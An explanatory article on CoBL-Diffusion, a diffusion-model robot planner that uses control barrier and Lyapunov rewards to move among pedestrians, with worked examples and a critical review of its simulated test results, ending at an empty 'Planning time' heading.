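# CoBL-Diffusion and Karen Leung's work on safe robot planning with generative models

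## The problem of moving among people and the tools the lab combines

CoBL-Diffusion is a planning method for mobile robots that share space with walking people. It generates a sequence of control inputs, or commands, that should bring the robot to a goal without taking it too close to anyone. Kazuki Mizuta and Karen Leung of the University of Washington released the paper, *CoBL-Diffusion*, in June 2024 and presented it later that year at IROS, a large annual robotics conference. "CoBL" stands for control barrier and Lyapunov functions, two tools from control theory for staying out of danger and making progress towards a goal, respectively. "Diffusion" refers to diffusion models, the kind of generative model behind many image generators. Mizuta and Leung trained theirs on recordings of pedestrians. Earlier work had used diffusion models to plan among fixed obstacles, and *CoBL-Diffusion*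 takes on the harder case of moving people.

Leung directs the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Lab (CTRL) in the university's aeronautics and astronautics department. The lab's stated ultimate goal is for people to trust robots whose software learns from data, and it uses control theory, machine learning and formal methods. Leung also works part-time as a faculty scientist in NVIDIA's Autonomous Vehicle Research Group, where she was a research scientist before she joined the university.

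Leung has said that safety involves more than avoiding collisions. In *Karen explores how humans and robots can safely and effectively interact*, a March 2026 interview with the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, she said that geometry can identify a collision, but that safe behaviour also depends on context, social norms and personal preferences. She wants robots to behave safely and also "to make humans feel safe around robots". For example, few people would call a delivery robot safe if it cut across a hospital corridor just in front of a patient on crutches, even if it didn't hit the patient. In the abstract of her talk *Towards trusted human-centric robot autonomy* (2024), however, Leung notes that keeping a sufficiently safe distance is at odds with fluent interaction, although people manage both in crowds all the time.

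She now studies this under the name "safety landscape", with a CAREER grant, a National Science Foundation award for early-career faculty. The grant is worth $652,065 and runs from June 2025 to May 2030, according to the foundation's *CAREER* award record. The project will gather data on how people behave at the edge of safe interaction, and the team plans to deploy its algorithms at Harborview Medical Center (Sprague, 2025, *Karen Leung wins NSF CAREER Award to build autonomous systems*). CoBL-Diffusion predates the grant and uses the simpler, geometric notion of safety as distance from people.

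### Control-theoretic and learned planners

The older way to make a robot safe starts from equations of motion. An engineer writes down how the robot moves, what the other party could do and which states count as collisions, then computes commands that avoid those collisions. Leung took this approach in earlier work on cars. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) put such a controller on a full-scale test car and described the work in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. They tested it on traffic weaving, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short stretch of road, as drivers do where a motorway entrance meets an exit. A high-level planner predicted the human driver's behaviour and updated the desired trajectory about three times a second. A lower-level tracking controller, running at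 100 Hz, followed that trajectory unless the situation became dangerous.

The team used backward reachability analysis to compute in advance which situations are dangerous. The method starts from the set of collisions and works back in time to find every relative state of the two cars from which the robot car could no longer escape if the other driver did the worst possible thing. The result is a value function that is positive where an escape exists and zero or negative where none does. On the road, the car's computer only has to look up the value. When the value fell to 0.05 or less, the controller used only steering and force commands that would keep it from falling further, whatever the other driver did. Within that limit, it followed the planned trajectory as closely as it could.

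A person drove the other car, first a virtual one at average speeds of about 8 m/s and then a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car at about 4 m/s. The robot car avoided collisions even when the other car swerved carelessly into its path, and it did so more smoothly than a controller that switches to full evasive action. In simulation, a baseline that assumed the human would hold speed and heading ended in a crash.

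These are good results, but the value function dipped below zero in all the experiments, which the theory rules out. Leung and colleagues traced this mainly to the model, which assumed that the robot car could set any steering angle at once, whereas the real wheels needed about two seconds to turn from one limit to the other. A safety margin large enough to give the steering time to catch up would have prevented the lane swap altogether. The controller was also over-cautious in places. The robot car could swerve in response to a human-driven car that was keeping to its own lane, slightly off-centre.

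The method also requires a lot of computation. The team described the relative state of the two cars with seven numbers and solved for the value function on a grid of roughly ten million points, which is coarse by the standards of the field. This took about 70 hours. Each additional number multiplies the number of grid points. If a third party's position added two numbers, with nine grid values each, the grid would grow 81-fold and the computation would take nearly eight months at the same speed. Nobody can plan for a crowded pavement this way. The team concedes in the paper that guaranteeing absolute safety even on a crowded road "may not be realistic".

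Learned planners have no such grid. A network trained on thousands of recorded walks can propose a plausible path through a crowd without anyone writing an equation for how crowds behave. It can also propose several distinct paths, say to the left or right of a couple, where an optimiser that starts from a straight line tends to find only one. But a path that resembles past walks may still run into someone, and nothing in the training rules that out. *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (Mizuta and Leung, 2025), which introduces their later planner CFM-MPPI, describes the same trade-off. Optimisation-based planners handle constraints explicitly but are sensitive to their starting guess and struggle in dynamic settings, while learned planners capture the variety of solutions but often do not reliably satisfy constraints. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025), from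 another group, calls safety under constraints a "critical challenge" for diffusion models.

### Diffusion models as planners

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real samples and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. They repeat this at many noise levels, from slight noise to pure noise, and the training error is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until a realistic sample remains. This is called the reverse diffusion process. Different starting noise leads to different samples.

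Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, applied this to planning with a model called Diffuser. It represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array, like a small image, with one column per time step and rows for the robot's state and actions. Many learned models of motion predict one state at a time, so small errors accumulate. Diffuser generates all the columns together. This also suits planning because the first move depends on where the last one has to end, so predicting strictly from first to last is the wrong order. Each denoising step makes only neighbouring moments consistent with each other, but many steps together make the whole trajectory coherent. After training only on straight-line runs, the model could produce V-shaped paths by combining familiar pieces.

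So far the model only imitates. To make it pursue something, Janner and colleagues added guidance. Let μ be the trajectory that the network proposes as the centre of the next denoising step, Σ the variance of the noise in that step, and J a reward that scores whole trajectories. Guided sampling then draws the next, slightly cleaner trajectory from

Normal( μ + λ Σ ∇J(μ), Σ ),

where ∇J is the gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and λ sets the strength of the push. Take a single coordinate with a gradient of 5 and λ = 1. Early on, with a variance of 0.04, the push moves that coordinate by 0.2. Near the end, with a variance of 0.0004, it moves it by 0.002. In this scheme the reward does most of its work while the plan is still rough.

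The formula comes from a probabilistic argument. Each moment of a trajectory counts as "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward. Requiring every moment to be optimal gives the model's own distribution, with each trajectory reweighted by the exponential of its total reward. The guided step approximates sampling from that distribution, provided the probability of optimality varies smoothly. A finite penalty can therefore make a trajectory rare but cannot exclude it. If passing through a pedestrian lowers a path's total reward by 5 units, the path keeps about 0.7 per cent of its original weight.

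Some requirements are simple enough to enforce without a gradient. Every plan has to start at the robot's current state, so Diffuser overwrites the plan's first state with the true one after each denoising step. It can fix the final state at a goal in the same way. In image editing this is called inpainting, where some pixels are given and the model fills in the rest. Once denoising is finished, the robot executes the first action and plans again.

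The approach appealed to later researchers because it keeps the reward separate from the trained network. A user can change the task without retraining, or combine two aims by adding their gradients. Janner and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward, but any differentiable formula works, including one from control theory.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A control barrier function (CBF) turns "stay safe" into a limit on the command at each moment. The standard account is by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*. It begins with a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. The function h is a CBF if in every state some available command satisfies

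dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, h may fall, but the closer it is to zero the more slowly it must do so.

Let h be the robot's distance to a wall in metres, and let α(h) be h times a rate of 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away, at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, and not at all at the wall. A robot that starts 2 m away and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed is 0.74 m away after one second and 0.27 m away after two, and it never touches the wall. At a lower rate of 0.2 per second, the robot could approach at only 0.4 m/s from 2 m away. Some earlier versions of the idea required that h never decrease anywhere in the safe set, which would forbid the robot to approach the wall from any distance.

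When the wall is replaced by a person, the change in h also depends on the person's motion, which the robot doesn't control. If someone 2 m away walks straight at the robot at 1 m/s, the robot may still advance at 1 m/s, because the gap then closes at the permitted 2 m/s. At 0.5 m, the gap may close at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the robot must back away at 0.5 m/s or faster. Computing the robot's allowed velocity requires the person's velocity as well as their position.

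A control Lyapunov function (CLF) does the corresponding job for progress. It is a function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and in every state some command must satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −γ(V),

with γ another increasing function that is zero at zero. Let V be the squared distance to a goal 10 m away, so V = 100, and require a decay of 0.1V per second, here 10 per second. At an approach speed of v, the squared distance falls at 2 × 10 × v. The robot must therefore approach at 0.5 m/s or more. At 2 m from the goal the same rule requires only 0.1 m/s, so the required speed tapers off as the robot arrives.

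The barrier condition matters because of a theorem about forward invariance, the property that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it. Ames and colleagues state the theorem for systems whose motion depends linearly on the command but may depend nonlinearly on the state. If h is a CBF and its gradient vanishes nowhere on the boundary of the safe set, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the condition in every state makes the safe set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity rules out jumps in the command when the state changes slightly. If a gust or a sensor error pushes the system out of the safe set, the same condition brings it back. In the wall example, it requires a retreat of at least 0.1 m/s at h = −0.1.

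Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that h is a CBF. A suitable command must exist in every state, but motor limits can rule it out. If a person walks at 1.5 m/s towards a robot whose top speed is 1 m/s, then at a distance of 0.2 m the robot would have to retreat at 1.3 m/s, faster than it can move. Distance alone is therefore not a CBF for that robot, and the theorem does not apply. The command must also affect dh/dt directly. Velocity commands do, but acceleration commands directly affect only the second derivative of distance, so Ames and colleagues need an extended version of the condition for robots that take them. The theorem also assumes that the equations describe the real machine, which they did not for the test car's steering.

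### The CBF-QP filter

The usual way to apply the theorem is to put a filter between the planner and the motors. The planner proposes a command, and the filter solves a small quadratic program (QP) to find the nearest command that meets the barrier condition. Because the command enters the condition linearly, a computer can solve the QP at every control step. With a single condition and no limits on the motors, the solution has a closed formula. Suppose the planner proposes moving at 1.2 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it. At 2 m from the wall, the filter changes nothing. At 0.5 m, it cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s but leaves the speed along it unchanged, since motion along the wall does not affect h. The 2020 car controller worked in much the same way, with the value function in place of h.

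A Lyapunov condition can go into the same program, but the two may conflict. For example, if a robot can only drive straight ahead, with an obstacle 0.3 m away and the goal 10 m away, the barrier condition allows at most 0.3 m/s but the Lyapunov condition requires at least 0.5 m/s. Ames and colleagues resolve this by relaxing the Lyapunov condition, which governs progress, with a slack term whose size is penalised. The barrier condition stays strict. In this example the slack must be at least 4, because V falls by only 6 per second at 0.3 m/s and the Lyapunov condition requires 10.

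Such a filter corrects only the current command, not the path ahead. If a person stands exactly between the robot and its goal, and the planner keeps commanding a straight line, the filter slows the robot until it nearly stops in front of them. The robot would need a different plan to go around the person. In *CoBL-Diffusion*, Mizuta and Leung use the barrier and Lyapunov conditions earlier, as rewards that guide the denoising while the whole trajectory can still change.

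## How CoBL-Diffusion generates a plan

CoBL-Diffusion takes a robot's start and goal and the movements of nearby people, and returns commands for the next 8 seconds. *CoBL-Diffusion* first poses this as a conventional optimisation problem. At each time step the robot has a state (here its position) and receives a command (here its velocity), and a known equation, the dynamics, gives the next state. The best sequence of commands has the lowest total cost among those that satisfy a safety constraint for every person at every time step. The cost can cover effort, smoothness, similarity to human walking and the final distance to the goal.

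Because the horizon is fixed at 8 seconds, the robot must average 1.25 m/s, roughly a normal walking speed, to reach a goal 10 m away. The planner also needs each person's position throughout those 8 seconds. Mizuta and Leung supplied these positions in advance in crowd simulations, but a robot on a real pavement would have to predict them.

### Learning human-like motion from data

The hard part of the optimisation problem is defining the cost function, because most people recognise natural walking when they see it but few could write it as a formula. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (Geldenbott and Leung, 2024), from the same lab, attempted something close to such a formula. It adds a markup factor to a standard trajectory optimiser, which penalises later movements more than earlier ones. The robot then turns early, so an oncoming person can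 tell which side it will pass on. The paper also adds an "inconvenience budget", which caps how much worse the robot's path may be than the path it would take with nobody around. Earlier planners that accounted for other people's welfare had no such cap, and their robots could end up moving backwards or freezing in place.

This planner also needs a model of how the person will respond. It alternates between solving for the robot's path and the person's path, which requires knowing where the person is going. Geldenbott and Leung report safer and more fluent encounters than with other social navigation methods. But each of their additions corrects a particular fault that somebody first had to notice.

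Mizuta and Leung use a diffusion model trained on pedestrians to produce human-like motion, and write formulas only for safety and progress towards the goal. They trained the model on 276,874 trajectories from the ETH dataset, which contains recordings of real pedestrians, and went through them 500 times. *CoBL-Diffusion* describes these trajectories as 8 seconds long, but their later paper on CFM-MPPI gives a range of 1 to 8 seconds for the same number of trajectories.

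### Three changes to Diffuser

CoBL-Diffusion builds on the published code of Diffuser, the trajectory planner by Janner and colleagues. Its network is a U-Net, an architecture from image processing that handles its input at several resolutions. Mizuta and Leung changed what the network generates, how they train it and how they distribute the noise.

No equation forces Diffuser's states and actions to agree. A plan might pair a velocity of 1 m/s, held for half a second, with two positions 0.7 m apart instead of 0.5 m. This mismatch would be a serious problem for CoBL-Diffusion, because its barrier condition depends on both a position and a command. If the robot will never be at that position, checking the condition there doesn't show whether the command is safe. CoBL-Diffusion therefore generates only commands. It computes the states with a rollout, which starts at the robot's true position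 and runs the commands through the dynamics one after another. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) had already done this for simulated cars. Its diffusion model generates accelerations and turning rates, and a simple vehicle model converts them into positions, so every trajectory is consistent with the vehicle model.

Diffuser can fix the goal by overwriting the last state in the array, but CoBL-Diffusion generates only commands, so it has no last state to overwrite. Mizuta and Leung instead feed the desired states into the U-Net at each of its resolutions, and the network bases the next set of commands on them. During generation, these states are noisy because they come from rollouts of noisy commands, so the network is given noisy states during training too.

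They found that this was still not enough to bring the robot to its goal, and added a second term to the training loss. The usual diffusion loss measures errors in the commands. The new term measures errors in the positions that result:

L_traj = (1 / (T + 1)) × Σ |x_t − x̂_t|²,

where x_t is the pedestrian's recorded position at time step t, x̂_t is the position from a rollout of the denoised commands, and the sum runs from t = 0 to T. Suppose a plan consists of eight one-second commands, each wrong by 0.1 m/s. If all eight are too fast, the robot finishes 0.8 m too far on. If they alternate between too fast and too slow, it finishes in the right place. A squared error on the commands is the same for both plans, but L_traj is about 50 times larger for the plan that is always too fast. Zhong and colleagues also trained on states as well as actions, because this improved the quality of their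 trajectories.

The remaining change makes the early commands settle before the late ones. An error in any command displaces every position after it, so refining the late commands achieves little while the early ones are still changing. Mizuta and Leung therefore scale the noise, in both training and generation, by a factor that rises linearly from 0.5 at the start of the plan to 1 at the end. The noise on the first command has half the usual standard deviation, or a quarter of the variance.

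### The barrier and Lyapunov rewards

The robot in the paper moves at whatever velocity the planner commands. Let p be its position and u its velocity, q and w the position and velocity of a person, and z the goal. The barrier function is the squared distance to the person minus the square of a chosen radius r:

h = |p − q|² − r².

The barrier reward is the amount by which the command meets the barrier condition:

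W_CBF = dh/dt + α(h) = 2(p − q) · (u − w) + α(h).

It is positive when the robot is approaching below the maximum speed the condition allows and negative when it is approaching faster. Its gradient with respect to the command is 2(p − q), which points from the person towards the robot. The person's velocity helps determine whether the command breaks the condition, but it doesn't appear in the gradient, so the direction and size of the correction depend only on the two positions.

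For the goal, V = |p − z|², and the Lyapunov reward is

W_CLF = −dV/dt − γ(V) = −2(p − z) · u − γ(V),

with the gradient 2(z − p), which points from the robot to the goal. This condition sets no deadline. If V must shrink by 0.1V per second, a robot that starts 10 m from the goal and does only the minimum is still 6.7 m away after 8 seconds. Arriving on time therefore also depends on the network, which receives the goal as the desired final position.

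Both gradients have a magnitude of twice the distance involved, because they are computed from squared distance, which changes faster with each step when the distance is large. If the robot is approaching someone too fast, the push is therefore twice as strong when that person is 3 m away as when they are 1.5 m away, though one might expect it to be stronger at the shorter distance. The size of the violation does not affect the push.

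Each gradient also changes only the command at the same moment, with the robot's position held fixed. A sidestep two seconds into a plan might leave more room at five seconds, but the gradient at five seconds doesn't change the earlier command. In CFM-MPPI, by contrast, Mizuta and Leung differentiate through the whole rollout, so a conflict late in the plan can change earlier commands. Zhong and colleagues did the same for their cars. CoBL-Diffusion has to rely on the trained network and repetition to adjust early commands for later conflicts.

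The experiments in the first version of *CoBL-Diffusion* apply the barrier reward only to the nearest person. Mizuta and Leung say the method extends easily to robots with other dynamics, but that is less clear for robots that take acceleration commands. Without the extended barrier condition for such robots, the reward's gradient would be zero, so the reward would not guide the plan.

There is a further mismatch between the conditions and the plan. Both conditions concern rates of change at an instant, while the plan is a list of commands, each held for a short time. Mizuta and Leung therefore also define discrete-time rewards, which use the change over a whole time step:

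W_dCBF = h_next − h_now + α(h_now), with α(h) smaller than h for positive h,

W_dCLF = −(V_next − V_now) − γ V_now, with γ a positive number.

If W_dCBF is zero or positive and h is positive now, h is also positive at the next step. In the simplest case, from *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020), h must keep at least a fraction 1 − γ of its value at each step. With γ = 0.2, h keeps at least 80 per cent of its starting value after one step and 11 per cent after ten. For a velocity-controlled robot, the gradient of the discrete-time barrier reward depends on where the robot and the person will be at the end of the step, so the person's movement does affect the direction of the push.

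### The algorithm step by step

Diffuser scales the reward gradient by the variance of the noise, so the reward has almost no effect near the end of denoising. Mizuta and Leung leave out the variance, so a given gradient changes the commands by the same amount at every step. They follow *Motion Planning Diffusion* (Carvalho, Le and colleagues, 2023), which did this for robot arms to keep its collision and smoothness costs effective in the last steps. Leaving out the variance departs from the probabilistic argument behind guidance, because it in effect gives the reward more weight as the noise shrinks.

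The algorithm begins with random commands, drawn with less noise for the early time steps. It also needs an initial trajectory to give to the network, for which it uses a straight line from start to goal unless the user has a better guess. One denoising step without guidance produces the first rough set of commands. The algorithm then repeats this loop until the last of the noise is gone:

1. Roll out the commands from the start to find the robot's position at every time step.
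2. Evaluate the barrier and Lyapunov rewards at every time step and compute their gradients.
3. Set a gradient to zero wherever its reward is already positive. This is called masking.
4. Multiply the remaining gradients by their coefficients and add them to the commands.
5. Roll out the adjusted commands to find the adjusted positions.
6. Overwrite the first position with the start and the last position with the goal.
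7. Feed the adjusted commands and positions to the network, and draw the next, less noisy commands from the distribution that it returns.

Masking is necessary because both rewards increase linearly with the command and have no maximum. Without it, the barrier gradient would keep pushing the robot away from people it was already passing at a safe distance. The masked reward is in effect the smaller of the original reward and zero, which is how Mizuta and Leung write the safety reward in the later paper.

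Overwriting the last position has a weaker effect here than in Diffuser, where it changes the plan itself. Here it changes only the network's input, so the robot finishes wherever the commands take it, which may be short of the goal.

After each correction, the plan goes through the network again, which may smooth out a movement that no pedestrian would make but may also undo part of the correction. The loop ends with a denoising step, so the algorithm doesn't evaluate the rewards after the last change to the plan.

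### A worked guidance step

The following example uses the paper's barrier coefficient of 0.3, but its two rates are only illustrative. At the first time step of a plan, the robot is at (0, 0), with distances in metres, and the current command is (1, 0), or 1 m/s to the right. A person at (3, 0.5) is walking to the left at 1 m/s. The radius is 1 m, and the barrier rate is 1 per second, so α(h) = h. Then

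h = 3² + 0.5² − 1² = 8.25

dh/dt = 2 × (−3, −0.5) · (2, 0) = −12

W_CBF = −12 + 8.25 = −3.75.

The robot is approaching too fast. The gradient is 2 × (−3, −0.5) = (−6, −1). Adding 0.3 times this, or (−1.8, −0.3), changes the command from (1, 0) to (−0.8, −0.3). Now h falls by only 0.9 per second, and the reward rises to 7.35.

The goal is at (10, 0), so V = 100. With a required decay of 0.1V, the original command has to reduce V by at least 10 per second. It reduces V by 20 per second, so the Lyapunov condition already holds and the algorithm masks the condition's gradient.

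The push's backward component is six times its sideways component, and a robot that was advancing at 1 m/s now retreats at 0.8 m/s. A pedestrian would more likely have kept walking and moved over a little. The push is mostly backward because the gradient lies along the line between the person and the robot. If the person were exactly in front, the push would have no sideways component. The same geometry makes a barrier filter stall in front of an obstacle. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) proves this for velocity-controlled robots.

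The step also overshoots, since about a third of the push would have satisfied the barrier condition. A CBF-QP would have applied only that much, giving a command of roughly (0.39, −0.10).

Repeated steps can turn the robot aside even when a single step doesn't. The new command moves the robot away from its goal, so the Lyapunov condition now fails. Unless the network changes the command first, the next step masks the barrier gradient and pushes the robot forward again. Because the goal lies straight ahead, this offsets some or all of the backward push but leaves the sideways 0.3 m/s. Over many such steps, the sideways part can grow until both the barrier and Lyapunov conditions hold, as they do at (0.5, −0.8), where the robot moves towards the goal while moving sideways. The network presumably helps too, since it learned from people who rarely walk backwards.

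With one-second steps and α(h) = 0.9h, the discrete-time barrier reward gives a gentler correction. At the end of the step, the robot would be at (1, 0) and the person at (2, 0.5), so the gradient is (−2, −1). The command becomes (0.4, −0.3), which meets the discrete-time condition and keeps the robot moving forward. However, the continuous-time rewards led to far fewer collisions in the paper's tests.

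### Gradients instead of a quadratic program

Mizuta and Leung could have used a CBF-QP to correct the commands during denoising, but chose not to because of the computation required. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that an ordinary filter solves one optimization problem per control cycle. Inside a diffusion model, the filter would have to correct every command in the plan at every denoising step. A plan with 20 time steps and 100 denoising steps would require solving 2,000 problems before the robot moved. Each gradient in CoBL-Diffusion needs only a subtraction and a multiplication.

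The other reason is that a strict quadratic program has no solution when no command meets all the conditions, which can happen if people surround the robot. Adding gradients always produces a command, but that command may break a condition, and the algorithm does not indicate when this happens.

Without strict constraints, the reward coefficients determine whether safety or progress takes priority when the two conflict. *CoBL-Diffusion* recommends a higher coefficient for safety. Mizuta and Leung used 0.3 for the barrier reward and either 0.1 or 0.01 for the Lyapunov reward, depending on the experiment. In the worked example, the command after the first push is (−0.8, −0.3), and the Lyapunov gradient is (20, 0). With a Lyapunov coefficient of 0.1, the next push adds 2 m/s and changes the command to (1.2, −0.3), which breaks the barrier condition again, with a reward of −4.65. With 0.01, it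 adds 0.2 m/s, and the barrier condition still holds.

A barrier coefficient three times the Lyapunov coefficient therefore doesn't ensure that safety takes priority, because the gradients also grow with distance. In the example, the person is about 3 m away and the goal is 10 m away. With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1, the barrier push is about 1.8 m/s and the Lyapunov push is 2 m/s, so the goal has slightly more influence than the person. The balance shifts as the robot moves, and coefficients that work when the goal is 3 m away may give safety too little weight when it is 15 m away.

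## How CoBL-Diffusion performed in its authors' tests and in those of others

Mizuta and Leung tested CoBL-Diffusion only in simulation. They trained it on the ETH recordings, then had it pass a single oncoming obstacle and cross a crowd taken from UCY, a separate set of pedestrian recordings. The simulated robot could switch to any velocity instantly, which no real robot can do.

They reported three measures, and lower is better for each. The collision rate is the share of runs in which the robot came closer to a person or obstacle than a set radius. Goal error is the distance between the goal and the robot's final position. Smoothness is the largest change in the velocity command from one time step to the next.

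### Baselines and variants

Two of the three baselines use the CBF-QP filter. The "CBF-QP" baseline starts with a straight line to the goal and filters each command along the way. The Diffuser baseline makes a whole plan with Janner and colleagues' model, then filters it.

The remaining baseline, velocity obstacles (VO), is an older geometric method with no learned parts. For each person, it computes which robot velocities would lead to a collision if the person and the robot both kept a constant velocity, and it picks a velocity that avoids all of these collisions. Suppose a person 4 m ahead walks straight at the robot at 1 m/s, the robot moves forward at 1 m/s, and the two must stay 1 m apart. The gap closes at 2 m/s, and the robot's motion relative to the person must point at least 14.5 degrees away from them (the angle whose sine is 1/4), so the robot must move sideways at about 0.52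 m/s or more. VO repeats this calculation as people move, so the chosen velocity can change suddenly when someone new gets in the way.

Mizuta and Leung also tested versions of their planner, each with one part changed. They removed the Lyapunov reward, switched to discrete-time rewards, or gave all time steps the same amount of noise. In another version, they replaced the barrier reward with a plain distance reward, |p − q|² − r², which ignores how fast the robot and the person are approaching each other.

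### One oncoming obstacle

In the simpler test, the robot had to travel 10 m in a straight line while an obstacle moved toward it along the same line. The planner was given the obstacle's motion in advance. With CoBL-Diffusion, the robot never collided and finished an average of 0.20 m from the goal.

The three baselines never collided either, but VO and CBF-QP changed their commands more abruptly. The largest change in commanded velocity averaged 0.45 m/s for CoBL-Diffusion, 2.0 m/s for VO and 10.8 m/s for CBF-QP. A robot that moves at walking speed could not carry out the CBF-QP command. The filtered Diffuser was fairly smooth but stopped 2.06 m from the goal.

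Mizuta and Leung report that goal error in this test rose from 0.20 m to 1.36 m without the Lyapunov reward. This suggests that the reward helped the robot reach its goal, although they write that it made no evident difference.

### A crowd of eight pedestrians

For the harder test, Mizuta and Leung chose one UCY scene with eight pedestrians. They set eight goals and ran each planner 25 times per goal, or 200 times in all. They gave the planner every pedestrian's actual future positions for the full 8 seconds. The barrier radius was 1 m and the collision radius 0.7 m, leaving a 0.3 m buffer.

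| Planner | Collisions | Goal error (m) | Largest change in command (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBL-Diffusion | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Same noise at all time steps | 8.5% | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| No Lyapunov reward | 20% | 3.60 | 1.66 |
| Distance reward instead of barrier reward | 42.5% | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| Discrete-time rewards | 48% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VO | 0% | 0.31 | 1.78 |
| Diffuser with CBF-QP | 29% | 7.94 | 1.74 |
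| CBF-QP | 62.5% | 0.07 | 4.98 |
| Recorded pedestrians | 74.5% | 0 | 0.08 |

CoBL-Diffusion's advantage over VO is smoothness. VO had no collisions and came slightly closer to the goal on average, but its largest change in command was nearly three times CoBL-Diffusion's, which was itself about eight times that of the recorded pedestrians. Mizuta and Leung argue that VO's jerky paths may be impractical, or unpredictable to the people nearby. That is plausible, but they didn't ask anyone to judge the two planners' motion.

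The filtered Diffuser did badly on every measure. Mizuta and Leung attribute its goal error to filtering after planning, because the filter pushes the robot off the finished plan and nothing brings it back. This supports their case for correcting the plan during denoising, but the Diffuser baseline also lacks their changes to the network and its training, which may explain part of the gap. Applying a filter to finished plans from their own network, with the guidance switched off, would have isolated the effect of when the plan is corrected.

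CBF-QP's 62.5 per cent is surprising for a method backed by a safety theorem. Mizuta and Leung report that it could not avoid several moving people but do not explain why. If the filter considered only the nearest person, as their rewards did, avoiding one person could have sent the robot towards another. A filter that considered everyone at once might have been a stronger baseline.

The distance reward probably failed because it acts too late. It is positive wherever the robot is more than 1 m away, so masking switches it off until the plan has entered the buffer. The barrier reward can turn negative several metres away if the robot is approaching too fast.

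With discrete-time rewards, the planner was smooth and accurate but collided in almost half the runs. Mizuta and Leung suspect that the Lyapunov reward has more influence in discrete time. The length of the time step may also matter, because the discrete-time gradient for a velocity-controlled robot is proportional to it. With steps of 0.1 s, for example, the same coefficient gives a push about ten times weaker. Mizuta and Leung do not report adjusting the coefficients for this.

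The pedestrians' 74.5 per cent collision rate, from 200 recorded walks of 3 to 8 m, counts losses of clearance, which may or may not involve contact. Mizuta and Leung explain that the 0.7 m radius is larger than the distance people actually need. Two friends walking side by side would probably count as colliding. The robot must also keep more distance than the people it learned from, so the guidance has to counteract the training data.

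### What one collision in 200 runs can show

CoBL-Diffusion's collision rate of 0.5 per cent reflects a single collision in 200 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 0.01 to 2.8 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the variants' rates, so the evidence that both the barrier and Lyapunov rewards help is fairly strong for this scene.

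But the runs all used the same eight people on the same eight paths. Repeating them with new random noise shows how consistent the planner is in this scene, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in other crowds.

The problem is worse for VO and CBF-QP, which involve no randomness. With the same start, goal and pedestrians, all 25 repetitions should turn out the same, so each method in effect had only eight runs. CBF-QP's 62.5 per cent is exactly five out of eight. VO succeeded in all eight, but if the goals were a random sample of such tasks, its true collision rate could still be as high as 37 per cent. The test therefore can't show whether VO or CoBL-Diffusion is safer.

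### When people's future paths are unknown

Mizuta and Leung also ran the crowd test giving the planner each person's true path for only the first few seconds and having it assume that everyone then walked straight on at constant speed. The collision rate was 1 per cent with all 8 seconds known, 0.5 per cent with four, 4 per cent with two, and 19.5 per cent when the planner knew only current positions and velocities. The difference between the two lowest rates means little, since they represent two collisions and one.

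*CoBL-Diffusion* claims that the planner still outperforms the other baselines and variants under these conditions. This is wrong for collisions. The planner collided in 19.5 per cent of runs, while VO had no collisions and the variant with the same noise at all time steps collided in 8.5 per cent. The planner collided in 39 runs, only one fewer than the variant without a Lyapunov reward.

The variants had full knowledge of the future, so the comparison is a hard one for CoBL-Diffusion. VO has less of this advantage, since it usually needs only current positions and velocities. But VO can update its choice as people move, whereas Mizuta and Leung describe no replanning for CoBL-Diffusion. A plan based on people's velocities at the start is likely to be poor by the eighth second.

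An outside test gave a similar result on a much wider range of scenes. In *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control*, Lee, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran CoBL-Diffusion on 500 UCY scenes. They assumed that pedestrians would keep a constant velocity, but checked for collisions against their true paths. They used DDIM, a faster way to sample from a diffusion model, with 50 denoising steps and ten rounds of guidance at each. They also enlarged the ETH training set with shifted, rotated and smoothed copies, because few of the recorded walks kept a distance of 1 m.

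CoBL-Diffusion collided in 10.2 per cent of scenes at a radius of 0.5 m and in 22.2 per cent at 0.7 m. Mizuta and Leung found a similar rate, 19.5 per cent, at 0.7 m with the same assumption about pedestrians. The two results at 0.7 m suggest that the robot collides in about one in five scenes when it must rely on simple prediction.

Lee and colleagues also tested MPPI, an optimiser that samples many command sequences around a reference, scores them and averages them, weighted by score. With a straight line as the reference, it collided in 10.0 per cent of scenes at 0.5 m and 16.4 per cent at 0.7 m. CoBL-Diffusion was no safer than this simple optimiser, which uses no learned model, but it finished closer to the goal, with an error of 0.05 m compared with about 0.5 m.

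Sanjay, Shaoul and Li (2026), in *Diffusion for Long-Horizon Multi-Robot Path Planning in Human-Shared Environments*, object that CoBL-Diffusion unrealistically needs to know people's full paths beforehand. This is true of the main crowd test, but they overlook the tests in which the planner had only partial knowledge and worked from simple predictions. Their own planner assumes a perfect prediction of everyone's movements for the next 3.2 seconds, whereas CoBL-Diffusion collided in 4 per cent of runs when it knew only two seconds. A fairer objection would be that CoBL-Diffusion becomes much less safe when it has to predict people's movements itself.

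### Planning time

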